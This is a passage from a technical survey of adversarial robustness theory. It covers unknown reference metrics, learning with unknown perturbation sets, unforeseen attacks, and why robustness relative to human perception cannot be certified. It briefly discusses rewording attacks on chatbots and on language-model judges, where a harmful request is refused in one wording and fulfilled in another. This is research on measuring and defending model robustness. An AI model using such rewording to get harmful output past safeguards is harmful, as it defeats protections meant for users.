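One sandbox record may not capture all of a program's behaviour. A program that erases documents only on 1 January produces a clean record on any other day, and some malware does nothing if it detects a sandbox. Longer and more varied runs help, but no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike on all inputs. Sandbox runs can therefore prove that two programs differ, but for most pairs they can't prove that the programs behave the same.

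Researchers can avoid the second problem by restricting the attacker to edits that preserve behaviour by construction, such as renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. Every altered file then keeps the correct label, so no sandbox run is needed to check it. The resulting set S(x) contains only programs that behave like x, but not all of them, so robustness over S(x) does not cover an attacker who rewrites the program in some other way.

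### Texts whose meaning must stay the same

For text, the natural reference is meaning. Spelling is a poor guide to meaning, as the single edit from "not good" to "now good" showed. Sentences with almost no words in common can also be equivalent for some tasks. A classifier of film reviews should treat "The film is excellent" and "I loved this movie" alike, but a translation program should translate them differently, because the first describes the film and the second describes the speaker. The reference therefore has to specify the task, as it does for images.

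Sameness of meaning is transitive if it requires two sentences to imply each other, but readers' judgments of it may not be. A reader might accept each step from "good" to "fine" to "acceptable" to "mediocre" as a fair rewording, and still reject the direct step from "good" to "mediocre". Kamberov's impossibility result then applies to any positive and negative review that such a chain connects.

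Language models that write free text raise a further difficulty, because f(x) = f(x′) is too strict a requirement. Two answers can use different words and agree completely. A natural extension of strong-robustness therefore needs two relations, one for prompts and one for answers:

Pr[ f(x) and f(x′) mean the same | x and x′ mean the same ] > 1 − η

A chatbot violates this condition for a pair of prompts if it refuses a harmful request in one wording and fulfils it in the other. The condition is useful only together with a measure of whether the answers are correct, because a chatbot that refuses everything also satisfies it, just as a constant classifier is always strong-robust.

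Randomness limits how small η can usefully be. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce answers with different meanings. If two runs on the same prompt agree in meaning 90% of the time, the model will fail for any η of 10% or less, even when rewording the prompt adds no further disagreement. A fair test has to compare the disagreement between reworded prompts with the disagreement between repeated ones.

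Text attacks also need a judge of whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. People can judge a few thousand pairs, but an automatic attack needs a faster judge, which in practice is often another language model. This brings back the circularity of LPIPS. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of rewordings that change the meaning. This hardly matters on a random sample, but an attacker who generates 1,000 such rewordings of one prompt can expect about ten to be accepted. The attack may then count as a success even though the model was right to change its answer. Having people check only the successful attacks would catch these cases with far less work than checking every candidate. It would still miss faithful rewordings that would have fooled the model but were rejected by the judge, because they never appear among the successes.

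## What can be guaranteed when the reference metric is unknown?

Every metric used to approximate human perception misjudges some images, so a designer may train a classifier against one metric and later find that people apply another. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a learning problem that a small model can solve robustly if the designer knows the metric before training, but that no small model can solve robustly if an attacker picks the metric afterwards.

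Earlier cryptographic results showed that some problems have no efficient robust classifier even under a known metric. In this construction, the problem is easy when the metric is known, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing the metric.

### Metrics that protect some features

The Hamming distance between two lists counts the positions where they differ, as ℓ0 does. A weighted Hamming metric gives each position i its own weight wᵢ > 0:

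Δ_w(x, z) = the sum of wᵢ over all positions where xᵢ ≠ zᵢ

The attacker may replace x with any z at a distance below 1, so it cannot change a position with weight 1. Döttling and colleagues use metrics that give weight 1 to every position in some set T and weight 1/n to the rest, where n is the number of positions. The weights outside T add up to less than 1, so the attacker can change all of those positions at once, but none in T.

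All these metrics have the same topology, and the distances they assign to any pair of inputs differ by at most a factor of n. The topological conditions of Wang and colleagues therefore give the same result for all of them, even though a classifier can be perfectly robust under one and fail completely under another.

### A model with room for one key

In the simplest version, the true label b is 0 or 1, and each input consists of three encrypted copies of it:

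x = (Enc(k₁, b), Enc(k₂, b), Enc(k₃, b))

Without the key to a position, nobody can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. The keys are so long that the model has room for only one. The metric protects two of the three positions.

If the designer knows that the metric protects positions 1 and 2, the model can store k₁, decrypt the first position and always give the right label. A designer who doesn't know the metric still has to choose a key. If the designer chooses k₁ again, the attacker picks the metric that protects positions 2 and 3, and replaces the first position with an encryption of the wrong label, at a distance of 1/3. Positions 2 and 3 still hold the right label, but the model can't read them, so it gives the wrong answer. The attacker discovers which key the model holds by altering each position in turn and checking whether the answer changes.

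A model large enough to store all three keys could decrypt every position and take a majority vote. The vote is correct under every metric in the class because the attacker can alter only one position. So a robust classifier exists even when the metric is unknown, but it requires a larger model.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The full construction has n positions, keys of ℓ bits each, and metrics that protect just over half of the positions. Döttling and colleagues prove three things:

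- If the designer knows the metric, a model of about ℓ bits is robust.
- A model of nℓ bits, which stores every key, is robust under all the metrics.
- If a model has fewer than nℓ/2 bits, an efficient attacker can pick a metric from the class and fool any efficient classifier that uses it.

The attack also defeats classifiers designed to flag altered inputs, because they respond to those inputs almost exactly as they do to genuine inputs with the other label.

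The proof has to rule out a model that keeps a useful fragment of every key. It uses a form of encryption in which any program that does noticeably better than guessing must contain enough information to recover the whole key. The keys are random and can't be compressed, so a model below the limit can read fewer than half of the positions. The attacker tests the model to find the positions it can read, then picks a metric that leaves them unprotected.

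Such encryption exists if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors. The attacker must also query the classifier many times and choose the metric after training. The limit on model size is essential because a model of unlimited size could store the entire training set and train a new classifier once it received the metric.

To illustrate the gap, the paper sets n = 10⁴ and ℓ = 10¹⁰. A model for a known metric then takes 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. For an unknown metric, the theorem rules out models below nℓ/2 = 5 × 10¹³ bits, about 6 terabytes. The paper prints 2.5 × 10¹², which is 20 times too low. (Its example also sets a parameter k to n/4, and kℓ would be 2.5 × 10¹³, so the exponent may be a misprint.)

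Döttling and colleagues conclude that robustness under an unknown metric essentially requires storing all the training data. This holds for a simplified version of the problem, in which the learner receives the keys directly. In the full version, each example carries a small piece of the keys, and the learner needs about 10¹¹ examples, totaling 10¹⁸ bits, to reconstruct them. A model that stores every key is therefore still 10,000 times smaller than its training data.

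### What the construction shows about photographs

The theorem rules out a general method for turning small classifiers, each robust for one metric, into one small classifier that is robust for all the metrics, on every problem that has them. It doesn't show that such a classifier is impossible for photographs. In the construction, each position reveals the label to anyone with its key and nothing to anyone else, and the keys have nothing in common. The visual features of a cat overlap far more. A network that detects ears can reuse much of the same computation to detect fur or an outline, and nobody has shown that each extra feature adds a large fixed amount to the network's size.

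It is also harder to defend against an attacker who chooses the metric to suit the model than to defend under a metric that is merely unknown. Suppose the metric protects three quarters of the 10⁴ positions. If the attacker picks which ones, the same argument rules out every model below about 2.5 × 10¹³ bits. If they are picked at random, a model with only 101 keys, or about 10¹² bits, can take a majority vote, and the attacker can alter more than half of its 101 positions under fewer than one metric in a million. Human perception is closer to the random case, because although the designer doesn't know it, it doesn't change to exploit a particular network.

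### What can make up for not knowing the allowed changes

Other theorists set no limit on model size and ask what information a learner needs if it doesn't know S(x), the set of allowed changes to x. The baseline is a learner that does know S(x). The flexibility of a class of classifiers is usually measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove that for a given VC dimension, robust learning with a known S(x) needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case. Their method trains many robust classifiers on random halves of the data and lets them vote.

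When S(x) is unknown, much depends on access to a perfect attacker. Given a classifier and a labelled input, a perfect attacker either returns an allowed change that causes a wrong answer or confirms that none exists. (The literature calls it a perfect attack oracle, but unlike the oracle h it doesn't supply true labels.)

| What the learner knows about S(x) | What else it needs | What it guarantees |
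|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A perfect attacker | Low robust error, for some classes of classifier |
| Nothing | One imperfect attacker that never adapts | Low error against that attacker |
| Nothing | The altered input and true label after every successful attack | A limit on the number of successful attacks |
| It belongs to one family, ordered by size | A perfectly robust classifier in the class | Low robust error |
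| It belongs to one of several such families | The same, plus a perfect attacker or permission to abstain | Low robust error, or few wrong answers if it may abstain |
| It is on a finite list | The same, plus the original input and label after every answer | A limit on the number of mistakes |

### Learning from an attacker

The first three rows come from *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021). The paper's simplest algorithm runs the perfect attacker on each training example, adds every successful attack to the data, updates the classifier and repeats until no attack succeeds.

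For example, suppose the data contain only −3, labelled "positive", and 3, labelled "negative". Each classifier answers "positive" up to some cut-off and "negative" above it. The attacker can move −3 by up to a and 3 by up to b, both unknown, so a robust cut-off must lie between −3 + a and 3 − b. If the learner guesses 0 and the attacker succeeds by moving −3 to 0.5, every cut-off below 0.5 is wrong. If the learner always guesses the middle remaining cut-off, each failure rules out at least half of those left, so with 1,024 possible cut-offs the learner needs at most ten failures to find a robust one.

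This class has a Littlestone dimension of ten, meaning that ten is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner with access to a perfect attacker can robustly learn a class for every possible S(x) exactly when this dimension is finite. If the cut-off can be any real number, the dimension is infinite. When a + b = 6, only one cut-off is robust, and the learner can't be sure of finding it in any finite number of guesses.

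A little slack removes this problem. If the robust cut-offs span a range at least 1 wide, the learner finds one within three guesses. *Tolerant* learning builds slack into the definition by measuring a learner's error under one set of changes but comparing it with the best error achievable under a larger set (*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, 2025).

Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that no perfect attacker exists for images that people can't tell apart. A person can confirm that a particular altered photograph looks the same as the original, but can't confirm that every such photograph gets the right label. Training against an imperfect attacker protects only against that attacker's future attacks, and only if the attacker doesn't adapt.

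If the learner instead updates after each successful attack, the Littlestone dimension limits the total number of successes. For a network with ten million 32-bit weights, counting the possible networks shows that this limit is at most 320 million. The true limit may be lower, but a guarantee of this size would be of little use in practice.

### Learning when the options are limited

Designers usually know something about the allowed changes. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that S(x) belongs to a known family. The easiest case is a family ordered by size, such as ℓ∞ balls of unknown radius. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust under the true S(x), and the VC dimension is finite, ordinary training data are enough. The learner finds the largest radius at which some classifier in the class is robust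 on every training example, and uses that classifier. The true radius can't be larger, so the classifier is also robust at the true radius, at least on the training data.

Training at the largest possible radius can still make a classifier keep the same prediction when the correct label changes, as it did with the MNIST networks of Tramèr and colleagues.

The method also fails if no classifier is perfectly robust. Suppose half the inputs are 0, labelled "positive", and half are 2, labelled "negative", and the radius is either 0.9 or 1.5. At 0.9, a boundary at 1 gives a robust error of zero. At 1.5, the balls around the two inputs overlap, so a classifier can be robust on at most one of them, and the best possible robust error is 50%. The boundary at 1 is robust on neither input at this radius, but any classifier that is robust on one input at 1.5 fails on the other at 0.9. The learner can't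 work out which radius applies from more data, but it can with a perfect attacker.

Uncertainty about the norm is harder to handle than uncertainty about the radius. If S(x) may be a ball in ℓ0, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes), ℓ2 or ℓ∞, there are four ordered families. Lechner and colleagues show that training data alone can be insufficient even when there are only two families and a perfectly robust classifier exists. A learner with access to a perfect attacker can train one classifier per family and use the attacks to choose among them or combine them.

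Without an attacker, the learner can train the same four classifiers and abstain whenever they disagree. One of the four is robust under the true norm, so on most inputs an attacker can make the combined classifier abstain but can't make it give a wrong answer. The definition penalises abstention only on unaltered inputs, so it is easy to satisfy in some cases. In the example with −3 and 3, a classifier that abstains everywhere except at those two points has zero loss for all a and b below 6, even though an attacker could stop it from answering by changing each input slightly.

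*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a finite list of N candidate sets. The learner predicts the label of an altered input, then sees the original input and its label. It runs one expert for each candidate set, follows the majority and drops every expert that was wrong. When none are left, it brings them all back. If a learner that knew the true set would make at most L mistakes, the paper's bound is (L + 1) × log₂ N. This is slightly too low, since it gives zero mistakes when N = 1, whatever L is. The proof leaves out the mistake that removes the last expert, and counting it gives at most 65 mistakes for L = 5 and N = 1,024, instead of 60. The corrected bound still grows slowly with N. The paper leaves infinite lists as an open problem.

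Another option is to learn the set. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generative model on examples of altered data and uses its outputs as S(x) for training and testing. Any guarantee then applies to the learned set, which may leave out changes missing from the examples.

Most of these theorems do not account for computing time. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) aims to reduce robust learning to an efficient training procedure for a known set, and says that this would also strengthen methods for unknown sets.

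### Attacks that training did not include

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, assume no access to the true set at all. The designer trains against a set A(x), and the attacker uses a larger set S(x). The question is how much worse the classifier does on S(x). They measure how far the features g can move within S(x):

V(g, S) = the average over x of the largest ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ for x₁ and x₂ in S(x)

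If L is the classifier's average worst-case loss, then

L(f, S) − L(f, A) ≤ ρ × σ × V(g, S)

where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with its features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. This is an averaged relative of the Lipschitz guarantee. It doesn't need a metric on the inputs, but it does need V(g, S), which the designer can't compute without knowing S.

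Dai and colleagues therefore look for an "expansion function" that bounds V(g, S) in terms of V(g, A). Such a function exists for linear features and norm balls, where doubling the radius, for instance, doubles the variation. For networks in general there may be none, because a network's features can be constant throughout A(x) and change sharply just outside it. Across 315 saved versions of a CIFAR-10 network, variation on larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets stayed below a modest multiple of variation on the perturbation set used in training. This is encouraging evidence about those networks and norms, but it doesn't prove anything about an unknown S.

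The theory suggests penalising V(g, A) during training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands the training attack, larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, small spatial shifts and recolouring.

| Training | Unaltered | Training attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, no penalty | 82.83% | 47.47% | 2.48% |
| ℓ∞, with penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 12.59% |
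| ℓ2, no penalty | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.33% |
| ℓ2, with penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 11.77% |

The penalty helps against attacks that training did not include, but the classifiers still fail on more than 87% of photographs, and one loses about ten points of ordinary accuracy. Adding the penalty to perceptual adversarial training works better, raising accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack from 9.8% to 30.8% with no loss on unaltered photographs. Dai and colleagues say their bounds can be loose and may poorly predict losses under unforeseen attacks.

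### Must a model of perception come first?

Mahloujifar and colleagues argue that an exact model of human perception is at least as hard to obtain as a robust classifier, because their resampling theorem would turn such a model into a robust classifier. They are replying to some critics of norm-based tests, who say that researchers must build the exact model first. But the theorem also requires a classifier that is already accurate on resampled images. A program that only judges whether two images look the same does not supply labels, unlike the aligned distance in Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4. The argument also does not account for computing time, and it requires "looks the same as" to be a transitive relation.

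The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate defining robustness from measuring and achieving it. We can define robustness without knowing the reference metric. Let S(x) contain every image that a chosen group of viewers, under fixed viewing conditions, can't tell from x. The robust error R(f, S) is then well defined, even if nobody can list the members of S(x). Kamberov's graph distance turns any such indistinguishability relation into a metric. Döttling and colleagues write that no single metric exactly captures imperceptible changes, since people overlook small shifts and rotations as well as changes to a few pixels. This is true of the usual norms, but not of metrics in general.

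Measurement is partly blocked. Suppose A(x) contains only changes that viewers overlook, and B(x) contains all the changes they overlook and perhaps others. Then

R(f, A) ≤ R(f, S) ≤ R(f, B)

Researchers can establish the lower bound by finding altered images that fool the classifier and asking viewers to confirm that they look unchanged. The upper bound needs a set B(x) that is certain to contain every image that looks unchanged, and nobody has one for photographs. As with norm balls, a set large enough to guarantee this would also include images whose true label has changed, which could make the upper bound too high to be useful. Researchers can therefore show that a classifier is not robust relative to human perception, but they can't certify that it is.

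Definitions that allow exceptions are easier to test. If viewers confirm that 3,000 randomly drawn pairs are each close and share a label, and the classifier gives both members of every pair the same label, its failure rate on such pairs is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This is enough to estimate η in strong-robustness, but it is little evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

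A designer can sometimes achieve robustness without knowing S(x), because a classifier that is robust on a larger set B(x) that contains S(x) is also robust on S(x). Döttling and colleagues prove that a small model can't always achieve robustness for a whole class of metrics, but their proof relies on an attacker who chooses the metric after training. Nobody has proved a similar barrier for a fixed reference such as human perception.
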